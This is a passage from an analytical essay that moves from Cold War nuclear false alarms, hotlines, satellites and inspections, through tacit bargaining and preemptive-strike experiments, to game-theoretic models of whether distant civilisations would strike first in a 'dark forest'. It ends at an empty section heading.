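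Technicians changed the computer program to recognise the error if it happened again. The error recurred on 6 June, and the Secretary of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter, reports that the change did not immediately catch it. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some crews started their engines again, but the president's command aircraft stayed where it was.

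The defence secretary, Harold Brown, warned Carter to expect more false alarms but saw "no chance" that they would lead to anything irreversible, because people would always check what the computers reported. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* summarises the political scientist Scott Sagan's objection that nervous officers might have sent up the bombers or done something worse if a real Soviet missile test had coincided with a computer fault, or if the two countries had been in a crisis. The launches in March 1980 suggest that such a coincidence was plausible. Soviet officers might also have detected the American response and reacted to it. When journalists asked about this danger, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet Union had equally good safeguards.

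Others think these stories have been embellished. The main public account is *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, which Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater wrote in October 1980 after investigating the June alarms. A commentary in Warrior Maven, a military news outlet, cites it as evidence that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", since none of the alarms led to the highest level of emergency conference. That is a fair description of what happened in calm years. But in a 1979 memo, Odom argued against launch on warning because the warning systems were not good enough to show that American missiles were under attack (National Security Archive, 2019).

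### What Petrov knew

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched missiles at the Soviet Union. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided almost at once that the alarm was false. He later said the system had shown only five missiles, and nobody would start a nuclear war with five. He also distrusted the system, which was new, and ground radars did not confirm the launches. Investigators concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket flames.

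Popular accounts present Petrov as the only barrier to war. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, for example, credits him with breaking protocol by not telling his superiors. But Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, writes that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted Petrov's judgement. Miles infers from this that Soviet commanders did not expect an attack, since commanders who feared one would have questioned such a quick dismissal of the warning.

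How convincing an officer finds an alarm depends heavily on how likely they already thought an attack was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system always detects a real attack and also gives a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given night is one in a million, an alarm raises it only to about one in a thousand. If the two countries are in a crisis and the chance is already one in a hundred, the same alarm raises it to 91 per cent. An officer who dismissed the alarm would be sensible in the first case but probably mistaken in the second.

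Earlier communication can prevent an accidental war even if nobody communicates during the false alarm itself. American officers in 1979 knew from years of diplomacy, trade and newspaper reports that no quarrel was serious enough to make a sudden attack likely. Petrov had less reason for confidence in 1983. Three weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board, and relations were worse than they had been in many years.

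### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staff rehearsed a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In the scenario, Soviet forces invaded western Europe with chemical weapons, and NATO responded with a few nuclear strikes and then a full attack. The exercise took place at command posts, without large troop movements. NATO held one every year, but National Security Archive (2013) counts at least four new elements in the 1983 version, so Soviet observers had some reason to watch it more closely than usual.

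American intelligence soon learned that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland had gone on alert. *Editorial Note*, by historians at the US State Department, includes a memo on the episode by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of American air forces in Europe. Soviet commanders had told each fighter-bomber regiment in East Germany to arm one squadron and have it ready to take off within thirty minutes. If the order applied everywhere, it covered at least 108 aircraft. One squadron asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected problem with weight and balance. Perroots's analysts concluded that the crews were loading a combination of weapons they had never loaded before, and that it was probably meant for war.

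Perroots's commander asked him whether to put more American forces on alert. Perroots advised against it because the evidence was too thin. In December he saw a fuller intelligence report that the Soviet alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He later wrote that he was uncertain what he would have advised if he had known this in November.

In 1984, American intelligence agencies told President Reagan that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war and that their talk of one was propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, reopened the question after Perroots retired. It read hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews with American and British officials, and reported in 1990 that the agencies had been far too confident. The board believed that Soviet leaders had seen a growing chance of an American first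 strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise, and that some Soviet forces "were preparing to pre-empt or counterattack" (quoted in National Security Archive, 2015). The Archive fought for twelve years to have the report released and presents it as proof that the war scare was real.

Part of the board's evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. He described Project RYaN, a Soviet effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack from signs such as full car parks at government offices. He said that during the exercise the KGB sent its foreign stations an urgent message, which wrongly reported an alert at American bases and suggested that preparations for a first strike might have begun.

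Miles argues that the board and later writers relied on Gordievsky and Western sources for what people in Moscow believed. He searched the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies and found no sign that their leaders feared an attack. East German officers knew the script of the exercise beforehand and noted that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Czechoslovak report on it was just over a page long. RYaN was still a research project whose staff were arguing about which signs to include, and they did not settle on a final list of 292 until 1986. The Soviet Politburo, which would have had to approve a pre-emptive attack, discussed domestic matters at its first meeting after the exercise.

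Miles also gives an ordinary explanation for the alert. Soviet forces often responded to large NATO exercises, and missile crews heard that the risk was higher because of the national holiday on 7 November. The strongest evidence is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise began simulating the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone who expected a real attack under cover of the exercise would have kept the aircraft ready.

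This is a strong case that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack and did not consider making one. It is less convincing about the airfields, because the evidence for the air alert does not depend on Gordievsky, who knew nothing of it, and the most important Soviet military files remain closed. Fraise and colleagues (2023), in *Able Archer*, think it is still too early to rule out a risk of escalation, particularly lower down the chain of command. On either reading, a war could have started without any leader wanting it. Perroots could have advised an American alert in response to the Soviet one, and Soviet pilots with armed aircraft might then have mistaken the American alert for the start of the attack they were guarding against.

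He made the right decision partly because he knew too little. Knowing more about what the Soviet air force was doing, but no more about why, could have made the situation worse.

### Why survivors see too little danger

The absence of nuclear war does not show that the danger was small, because nobody would be alive to record a war that killed everyone. Imagine 1,000 worlds like Earth, each with a three per cent chance every year of a war that leaves no survivors. After 77 years, the time from the first Soviet test to 2026, about 96 of them would still be inhabited. Historians on those worlds would find no such war in their records, just as they would if the yearly chance were 0.001 per cent.

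Survival gives an outside observer some evidence about the risk. If the yearly chance were a tenth of one per cent, about 926 of the worlds would survive, compared with about 461 at one per cent. An outsider who picked a world at random and found it intact would therefore have some reason to favour the lower risk, but this would not help much in choosing between those two figures. Philosophers disagree about whether people inside a surviving world can use their own survival as evidence in the same way, because those people could not have observed anything else.

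People survive near misses and can record them, but their records still undercount severe crises, because those are the most likely to end in war. Suppose half of the 1,000 worlds go through one severe crisis, each with an even chance of being destroyed by it, and the other half have none. Of the 750 worlds that survive, 250 have had a severe crisis. Historians in the surviving worlds would conclude that such crises happen to one world in three, when the true figure is one in two.

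Survivorship bias is much weaker for wars that leave people alive. A nuclear war in 1962 would have been a catastrophe for North America, Europe and the Soviet Union, but people in Argentina would probably have survived to record it. A limited nuclear war would also have left observers, so the absence of one since 1945 is evidence that governments have been reluctant to use these weapons. The bias would be complete only for a weapon that killed a whole civilisation, such as the near-light-speed projectiles in *The Killing Star*.

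Secrecy also hides danger, because governments classify their accidents. Some of the false alarms of 1962 became public only decades later. Publicity can exaggerate the danger, because dramatic stories spread further than corrections. Gordievsky's telegram and Brzezinski's phone call are both better known than the doubts about them. Counting famous near misses is therefore an unreliable way to estimate the yearly risk. They do show that false warnings and unauthorised acts happened repeatedly on both sides, and that several ended harmlessly because a particular person was cautious.

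### Talking: the hotline

During the Cuban crisis, the two governments could exchange messages only slowly. A long letter from Khrushchev on 26 October took about twelve hours to reach Washington and be translated. A second, tougher letter arrived before Kennedy had answered the first, and his advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or lost control. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled handing urgent telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he had his reply read out on Moscow radio because that was faster.

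The two countries agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line, and it began working that August. It used teleprinters, since a written message gave leaders time to think and was easier to translate accurately. Its first serious use came during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that they were going only to help the ship. Soviet vessels in the area could see where the aircraft went.

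A hotline lets governments state their intentions, but it doesn't make those statements credible. A government that had just launched a first strike could also call it an accident. Johnson's message worked because he had no reason to lie and because Soviet observers could soon check what he said. In 1976, the superpowers agreed on a procedure for urgent hotline messages about nuclear incidents that might lead to war, so officials at least would not have to invent the wording during an emergency.

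The United States and the Soviet Union could exchange messages quickly and understand them without feeling any safer. Five days after the false alarm of November 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a private letter calling the mistake "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his complaint was "inaccurate and unacceptable", although one State Department adviser found the draft reply gratuitously insulting. The Soviet government answered that it was not satisfied.

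### Watching: spy planes and satellites

Governments can learn about each other's weapons without permission by observing them from above. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union open their skies to each other's aircraft. Soviet leaders refused, and American U-2s flew over the Soviet Union from 1956 until a missile brought one down in May 1960. Three months later, the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite. That one mission had photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

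The photographs showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared, which made a surprise Soviet attack seem less likely. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official publicly announced how far ahead the United States was, and Soviet leaders learned that their bluff had failed. Some historians think this encouraged Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba, an example of how information that reassures the stronger side can frighten the weaker one.

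Both countries eventually accepted being watched. In the 1972 agreements on missile defences and launchers, each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to hide missiles in ways that would prevent counting. Each could use satellite images to count missile silos, large radars and submarines under construction. The images revealed capabilities and also gave indirect evidence of intentions, because preparations for a large war would normally involve visible changes at bases and ports. However, a surprise attack by missiles already on alert might involve no such changes.

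Spies could sometimes give a better idea of what the other side was thinking. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, reported during the Able Archer exercise that the alliance was not preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored the circuits that would have carried a real order to use nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise one. This access to NATO's secrets probably made the exercise safer.

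### Inspecting: from 1958 to 1987

The first attempt to agree on inspections to guard against surprise attack failed. In November 1958, experts from five Western and five Communist countries met in Geneva. The Western experts wanted a technical discussion of how observers and instruments could monitor missiles, bombers and other forces. The Soviet side wanted to discuss political measures as well, such as withdrawing foreign troops from Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. They talked for more than five weeks without agreeing on an agenda, and they never met again.

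The dispute was also about military vulnerability. A country with a few vulnerable missiles depends on keeping their number and location secret, since an attacker could use an inspector's map to choose targets. The Soviet Union was in that position in 1958, and inspection would have revealed its weakness and helped an attacker find its missiles. Inspection is safest for countries whose forces could survive an attack even if the enemy knew where most of them were.

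By the 1980s both superpowers had such forces, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, was willing to accept inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them within three and a half years. Inspectors counted the missiles at the start, watched their destruction and made short-notice visits. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. The factory made a permitted missile that, in its container, was hard to tell from a banned one, so the inspectors measured large shipments as they left and could look inside some of them.

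Inspections revealed capabilities in much finer detail than satellites could. Accepting them was also credible evidence that a government intended to comply, because opening a secret factory to a rival is a much bigger sacrifice for a government that plans to cheat. But that reassurance lasted only until 2001, when the inspections ended as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the treaty ended in 2019.

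### Which channels remain in 2026?

The United States and Russia have lost the channels that gave them the clearest view of each other's weapons. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and the treaty has now expired.

| Channel | What it can reveal | Situation between the United States and Russia in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embassies and meetings | Stated intentions, and how the other government makes decisions | Still available, though relations are poor |
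| Hotline | Stated intentions, within minutes | Still available, if the other side answers |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Capabilities and sometimes real intentions | Still available, but unreliable |
| Satellites | Missile sites, bases and some preparations for war | Still working, with sharper images than in 1972 |
| On-site inspection | Warheads on a missile and the contents of containers | No longer available for long-range nuclear forces |

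Private companies now have their own satellites too, and in 2021 academic researchers used commercial images to find China's new missile silos. But the United States and Russia no longer have a nuclear arms treaty in force that forbids them to hide missiles from each other's satellites. A separate 1988 agreement requires each to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles in advance, which reduces the chance that the other will mistake a test for an attack.

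Governments do not always use the lines they have installed. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary tried to call his Chinese counterpart, who declined the call.

The superpowers avoided war from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 until 1963 with no hotline, almost no inspection and, for most of that time, no satellites. This shows that deterrence can last for at least fourteen years without them, though the false alarms and the Cuban crisis make it hard to say how much deterrence contributed to the peace.

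But the two countries knew a great deal about each other in those years. They had embassies in each other's capitals and sat together at the United Nations, and Khrushchev had toured the United States in 1959. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for the West, supplied missile manuals that helped American analysts identify the sites in Cuba. During the 1962 crisis, the president's brother could meet Dobrynin in Washington and explain what Kennedy was prepared to give up. Even Americans who distrusted everything Soviet officials said knew that those officials had families and cities to lose and remembered the Second World War. The years before the hotline were therefore not a test of deterrence between sides with no contact and nothing in common.

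## Can rivals hold back without talking to each other?

Better evidence about silent rivals comes from people who could barely talk to each other, or chose not to, and still used less violence than they could have. Soldiers have done this during wars, and researchers have put students in a similar position in laboratories.

### Meeting at Grand Central

Schelling (1957), in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, studied what he called tacit bargaining, in which the two sides can communicate only partly or not at all. He began with people who want the same thing. A couple who lose each other in a department store can often meet again, because each looks for a place so obvious that the other will think of it too. Schelling asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement and no way to get in touch. More than half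 chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

An option that stands out in this way is called a focal point. Which option stands out depends on what people have in common. Grand Central stood out to people from New Haven because their trains arrive there, but people from elsewhere might have chosen Times Square. It also helps if the option is unique. On a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven people who headed for the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

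Focal points can also settle conflicts. In another of Schelling's puzzles, two commanders each want as much land as possible but do not want to fight, and each must send troops to a line without knowing where the other will send his. Most people playing each commander chose the river. The other fifteen drew fourteen different lines. The river may give one commander the worse land, but he has no way to propose a different line.

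Schelling concluded that a silent agreement needs a limit that differs from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against each other's armies. Allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which a rule of "no gas" avoided. But these enemies had communicated about gas, since a 1925 treaty banned its use and Churchill and Roosevelt publicly threatened to retaliate if Germany used it. Japan did use gas in China, whose army could not reply in kind, so a simple rule was not enough without the threat of retaliation.

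### What each side left alone in Korea

Both sides in the Korean War of 1950–53 held back from attacks they might have made. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* lists the main ones. The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan or the vital port of Pusan, and they attacked ships at sea only from the shore.

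The limits were easy to recognise. The Yalu River marks most of North Korea's border with China, and water surrounds the rest of the peninsula. Schelling thought both sides could recognise a ban on all atomic weapons, but not a limit on their size or targets, because no particular size or target was an obvious place to stop.

Some of this restraint probably came from weakness, since China would have had trouble attacking Japan. The two sides also talked, in armistice negotiations that began in July 1951 and lasted two years. The air war is a better example of a silent bargain. Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones over North Korea, and American officials who knew about it kept quiet, partly to avoid public pressure for a wider war.

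Silence had already failed badly in October 1950, when Chinese troops entered North Korea in secret. Slantchev, in *Feigning Weakness*, quotes Schelling, who was puzzled by the secrecy. If China had wanted to keep American and allied forces away from its border, a large, obvious deployment might have persuaded them to stop. By hiding its troops, China gained surprise but gave up any chance of deterring the advance. It had sent a warning through the Indian ambassador in Beijing, but American leaders thought it was a bluff.

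Schelling considered the limits in the Korean War and the absence of gas attacks stronger evidence that war can be limited than anything in his theory. He did not think his puzzles showed how often silent agreements succeed. They are more useful for predicting which limit two enemies will choose if both are looking for one.

### Truces in the trenches

During the First World War, soldiers on parts of the Western Front kept unofficial truces for weeks against their commanders' wishes. The sociologist Tony Ashworth reconstructed these truces from diaries, letters and memoirs in *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* (1980). He estimated that an average British division had such a truce on about a third of its tours in the line. Many began at mealtimes. Both sides brought up their rations at about the same hour, and each could shell the other's supply road, so a battalion that did so could expect to go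 hungry the next night.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod argued that these soldiers were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a side does better by attacking whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. Peace is therefore harder to keep than in a stag hunt, where nobody gains by attacking a peaceful neighbour. In a single encounter, the soldiers would have had every reason to shoot, but they had to consider retaliation because they would face the same enemy the next week.

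Soldiers kept a truce going partly by showing they could break it. Snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they made a hole, which proved they could have hit a man. Gunners obeyed orders to fire by shelling the same place at the same time every day, so the enemy could keep clear. If one side broke the truce, the other might fire back two or three shells for each one it received and then stop. Units leaving the line told their replacements about the arrangement.

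Soldiers in the First World War trenches could also repair mistakes. Axelrod retells a British officer's story about a shell that burst while men from both sides were standing in the open, sending everyone diving for cover. A German then shouted an apology, said he hoped nobody was hurt, and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

Headquarters eventually ordered raids on enemy trenches, which soldiers could not fake. A patrol could hide in a shell hole and report that it had met nobody, but a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties. Axelrod thought frequent raids destroyed the truces because neither side could predict the next attack or retaliate in a measured way. The truces show that small groups can limit everyday killing, but they never stopped a major offensive, and governments that wanted to keep fighting could still do so.

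### Silent trade

In the fifth century BC, the Greek historian Herodotus described an even quieter kind of cooperation, in which Carthaginian merchants and local people in Africa traded without meeting and neither side cheated. The merchants laid out goods on a beach, returned to their ships and sent up smoke. The local people then came down, put gold beside the goods and withdrew. If the merchants came back and thought the gold was too little, they returned to their ships and waited for more.

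Travellers told similar stories about West African gold for the next two thousand years. In 1974, the historian Paulo de Moraes Farias argued that these stories rested on hearsay and literary tradition, not on reliable witnesses. Silent trade may have happened in some places, but it is poor evidence of how strangers treat each other. If the Carthaginians did return year after year, both sides had time to learn the routine, and either could have stopped coming after being robbed.

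### Strangers with a red button

Rivals in historical cases always had some way to communicate, but a laboratory experiment can remove communication completely. In *Preemptive strike*, Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013) paired people who knew nothing about each other and gave each of them 1,500 yen. For sixty seconds, each could press a red button. The first to press it paid 100 yen, took 1,000 yen from the other player and disabled the other's button. If neither pressed, both kept all their money.

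Almost half of the players struck. When only one player in each pair had a working button, just one of 26 used it, so fear seems to have been a much stronger motive than spite. *Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) and *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) each describe a later experiment with the same 100-yen cost of striking but different stakes. The last column shows how likely an attack must be before striking pays better on average than waiting, assuming that when both players strike, each is equally likely to be first.

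| Experiment | Money at the start | Victim's loss | Players who struck | Striking pays if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, 2013 | ¥1,500 | ¥1,000 | Almost half | 18% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 | ¥500 | ¥400 | About 40% | 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | ¥1,000 | ¥500 | 19% | 33% |

In the 2013 game, so many people struck that a player who guessed the rate correctly would have done better to strike too. In the 2017 game, most people waited, and those who struck out of fear would have earned more on average by trusting a stranger. In 2016, groups of three facing one person struck about twice as often as individuals facing each other, possibly because the group had more money to lose.

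A later experiment casts some doubt on the claim that spite hardly matters. In *The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior*, 57 per cent of players attacked when both could, but 32 per cent of those who had nothing to fear also attacked. When players who could both attack were also given a button that only protected them, 46 per cent chose it and 13 per cent attacked. *War or Peace?* found the same preference among American, Chinese and Japanese players, most of whom switched from attacking to defending themselves when they could. These results support Jervis's view that purely defensive weapons make it easier for frightened rivals to keep the peace.

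Fear can be even stronger when the game lasts longer. In *Trust on the brink of Armageddon*, Abbink and de Haan (2014) let pairs earn money over many rounds. In any round, a player could launch a strike that wiped out the other's earnings, sharply reduced their future income and left them unable to retaliate. Up to 80 per cent of players struck, although it brought them no profit. They found no sign of pure nastiness, but players strongly feared it in each other. Pairs that built up trust were much less hostile.

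*Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2019) added weapons to this game. The player with more weapons could destroy the other safely, while a strike between equals ruined both. Players struck in 13 of 29 pairs when each could see the other's stock, but in only 3 of 29 when stocks were secret. In 16 of the pairs with secret stocks, one player was ahead at some point but did not know it and never struck. When one player started with a small, visible lead, players struck in 21 of 30 pairs. Not knowing a rival's strength can therefore make an attack less likely, provided that an attacker who misjudges it might be destroyed.

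### What messages add

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports an experiment on preventive attack in which talking had a clear effect. Two players divided 10 tokens and then another 10. A rising player made the offers, and a declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. Each player lost 5 tokens if they fought. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning at first but only 30 per cent later. Fighting at once was therefore worth 11 tokens on average to the declining player, but the rising player could hand over at most 10 before the balance shifted.

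Without messages, declining players started a war in the first stage 57 per cent of the time. When players could first chat freely for two minutes, the rate fell to 29 per cent. It was 37 per cent when the same two people played all twenty rounds without chatting. The chat seems to have helped them settle on an equal split as a focal point. Declining players rejected an offer of 5 tokens in the first stage 66 per cent of the time without chat and 31 per cent with it. Just announcing a plan for the second stage made no difference.

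Rivals could avoid war without talking and could still go to war after talking. Talk can also be hostile. In a laboratory game by Tingley and Walter, threats with no direct effect on payoffs deterred rivals in the early rounds, but players who had made threats became more eager to fight. The players risked small sums, shared a language and had read the same instructions.

### Why retaliation needs a quick reply

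Repeated contact helps rivals hold back because a side that strikes now loses the later benefits of peace. *Dark Forest Theory* calculates how patient the two sides have to be. Suppose any strike leads to strikes in every later round. In each round, a side gets *w* if both hold back, *g* if it strikes a restrained rival, and *p* if both strike, where *g* > *w* > *p*.

With *w* = 3, *g* = 5 and *p* = 1, a side that strikes gains 2 at once and then loses 2 in every later round, compared with continued restraint. If it values each round half as much as the one before, restraint is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, and striking is worth 5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 6. A side that values each round at less than half the one before will strike.

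In general, the next round must be worth at least (*g* − *w*)/(*g* − *p*) as much as the present one. If a side discounts the future at a yearly rate *r*, a payoff that arrives after a round-trip delay of τ years is worth e^(−*r*τ) of its full value. Retaliation therefore deters a strike when

*r*τ ≤ ln((*g* − *p*)/(*g* − *w*)).

For the payoffs above, the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. This table shows the highest discount rate at which each side would still hold back.

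| Distance | Round-trip delay | Highest yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest star | 8.5 years | 8.2% |
| 50 light years | 100 years | 0.69% |
| 200 light years | 400 years | 0.17% |
| The star cluster M13 | About 50,000 years | 0.0014% |

The British government has long used a discount rate of 3.5 per cent a year to evaluate ordinary public projects. At that rate, retaliation would deter a civilisation only if the delay were less than about twenty years, so its neighbour would have to be within ten light years. Even a civilisation that cared equally about all its future generations could be too impatient to be deterred. If it had a 0.2 per cent chance each year of dying out for unrelated reasons, it would have to discount the future at about that rate, which is too high for retaliation to deter it after a delay of 400 years.

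Even these limits are generous, because they hold only if the victim survives to retaliate and each side sees correctly what the other has done. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (2025) distinguishes two ways the second condition can fail. In a misperception, one side observes the other's action wrongly. Sparta, for example, might have mistaken a junior Athenian commander's unauthorised move for Athenian policy. In a misunderstanding, one side does not know how the other interpreted an earlier action. Athens might have built ships without realising that Sparta saw this as a threat. The German who shouted his apology cleared up both kinds of error in a few seconds. An apology sent from 200 light years away would take two centuries to arrive, and the other side might have launched its retaliation by then.

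Schelling suggested building trust by dividing a large bargain into small steps. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to charity, either may cheat once the other has paid. If they give in small instalments, neither risks more than one. But each side has to see the other's last payment before making the next. With a delay of 400 years, ten exchanges would take 4,000 years.

### What strangers in space would lack

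Civilisations light years apart would have to manage without much of what made restraint possible in these cases:

- In Korea, each side knew that the other had found its bases and left them alone. A civilisation that has never been attacked cannot tell whether its neighbours are holding back or have not noticed it.
- Soldiers could answer a broken truce with a few extra shells. If the only weapon that can reach a neighbour would destroy it, neither side can fire a warning shot or punish a small offence.
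- A battalion could explain a truce to its replacements in one evening. A civilisation would have to keep the same policy for centuries while its institutions, and perhaps its species, changed.
- Schelling's subjects knew the same city. Physics might provide some common landmarks, and in 1959 Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed searching for alien signals near the radio frequency that hydrogen emits. This could help strangers find each other, but it would not tell them which limits the other side would respect. "Never attack" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but so is "always attack".
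- Players in the laboratory knew that their opponents were people who wanted money and were probably nervous. Even so, in some of the games about half of them struck.

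## Do models of two civilisations in space predict a first strike?

Researchers cannot observe two civilisations finding each other, so they have built models instead. Whether the models predict a first strike depends heavily on their assumptions about weapons and motives.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis first modelled the Cold War as a two-player game in which war is risk-dominant, meaning that attacking is the safer choice for a side that has no idea what the other will do. They then replaced the Soviet Union with an unknown civilisation. In a passage that Dam quotes, they reasoned that humans cannot communicate with extraterrestrials and that "our risk dominant strategy is to attack first". They did not recommend an attack, and wrote that such a conclusion "might be premature". They thought it would be very dangerous to spread news of a civilisation's location, because anyone who knows the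 location can make contact fairly easily.

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis were right to be cautious, because the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war in the situation the game was meant to describe. They could correctly answer that the superpowers were able to talk, but the game does not show how much difference talking made. It also assumes that attacking first brings an advantage, which must depend on whether the weapons work.

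### Liu's two axioms and five more conditions

In *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), Changkun Ou worked out what must be true for Liu's argument to succeed. Ou reads the first axiom strictly, to mean that a civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it does not. Under the second axiom, matter is limited, so one civilisation's growth eventually leaves less for the others.

Two civilisations that fit both axioms can still live in peace if they can verify intentions, enforce agreements or exchange messages quickly. Even imperfect enforcement can work. If strikes succeeded 70 per cent of the time, an authority that destroyed 49 per cent of attackers would be enough to make waiting the better choice. Ou adds that very strong defences can also keep the peace, since a strike that cannot succeed is not worth even a small loss.

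To rule out these peaceful cases, Ou adds five conditions:

- No authority can enforce agreements.
- Nobody can verify intentions, so every message of peace is cheap talk.
- Light delay puts each side's information out of date and makes exchanges too rare to build cooperation.
- A weak civilisation may become far stronger in less time than one exchange of messages takes.
- Once two civilisations have located each other, there are at least some circumstances in which striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

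Ou proved that if any one of the five conditions is dropped, some part of the dark forest argument can fail. The last condition leaves open how common those circumstances are, so including it does not amount to assuming that Liu is right. Ou's equations do not include the second axiom, so fear is enough to produce the attacks in this model, without any competition for resources.

Ou measures the basic danger as π, the chance that the other side will strike whatever anyone else does. It combines the chance that a neighbour is hostile now with the chance that a peaceful neighbour will become a deadly threat before anyone can check. If each is five per cent, π is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or just under ten per cent. Ou acknowledges that this treats every civilisation that becomes able to destroy another as willing to do so. That is a strong assumption, since the same method would have counted France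 as a future attacker of Britain when France built its first bomb.

### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Suppose π is ten per cent. A nervous civilisation might reason that if there is a ten per cent chance of being attacked, ten per cent of peaceful civilisations will attack out of fear. The total chance of attack is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. This frightens more of them, which raises the chance to 27 per cent, and so on. After 43 rounds it is above 99 per cent. In symbols, each round follows the rule

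*r*ₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)*r*ₙ,

and the result approaches certainty for any π above zero. Ou argued this in an earlier version of the essay and corrected it in September 2026.

The error is in the step from fear to action. The rule assumes that the share of peaceful civilisations willing to strike always equals the chance of being attacked, and nothing in Liu's axioms or the five added conditions implies this. Ou's corrected rule is

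*r*ₙ₊₁ = π + (1 − π)*F*(*r*ₙ),

where *F*(*r*) is the share of peaceful civilisations that would strike if they thought the chance of attack was *r*.

If none of them would strike until that chance reached 30 per cent, *F*(0.1) is zero and the danger stays at 10 per cent in every round. If all of them would strike at 5 per cent, it rises to 100 per cent in one round. If a fifth would strike at 5 per cent and the rest only above 50 per cent, it rises to 28 per cent and stops. The arms race in Baliga and Sjöström's model spreads or dies out for the same reason. Liu's chain of suspicion leads to certain attack only if enough civilisations would strike when they see a small risk of being attacked, so we next need to work out how large a risk would justify a strike.

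### How much fear justifies a strike?

In Ou's model, two civilisations have located each other. A strike by either one destroys the other with probability *q*. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. A civilisation loses *K* by striking and *M* if it goes extinct. The chance that the other side strikes is *r*.

A side that waits is destroyed if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is *rqM*. A side that strikes is destroyed if its own strike fails and the reply succeeds, so its expected loss is (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Striking is therefore better when *r* is above

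*r*\* = 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*).

Doubt alone does not justify a strike, even when the stakes are very high. In the formula, raising *M* makes waiting worse, but it also makes a failed strike worse, so the threshold never falls below 1 − *q*. If strikes succeed 70 per cent of the time, a civilisation that puts the chance of attack below 30 per cent should wait, however much it fears extinction.

The next table uses that success rate, ten per cent hostile civilisations and a negligible cost of striking.

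| What A expects peaceful civilisations to do | Chance that B strikes | A's risk of destruction if it waits | A's risk of destruction if it strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wait | 10% | 7% | 21% |
| Half strike | 55% | 38.5% | 21% |
| All strike | 100% | 70% | 21% |

Restraint and war are both equilibria, because A is three times safer waiting if peaceful civilisations all wait, and much safer striking if they all strike. If A thinks they are equally likely to wait or strike, striking nearly halves its risk and is therefore risk-dominant. A is safer striking once it expects more than about 22 per cent of them to strike.

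Striking is risk-dominant whenever *q* exceeds (1 − π)/2, which is 0.45 when ten per cent of civilisations are hostile. Ou also proved that if each side has a slightly inaccurate reading of *q*, both strike when their readings are above 0.45 and wait when they are below it. Chassang and Padro i Miquel found the same effect in their model of surprise attack. At *q* = 0.7, a little uncertainty about *q* therefore removes the peaceful equilibrium. The proof requires both sides to know what game they are playing and to know that the other knows it, and two civilisations that had just found each other might not.

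### Two simulations that disagree

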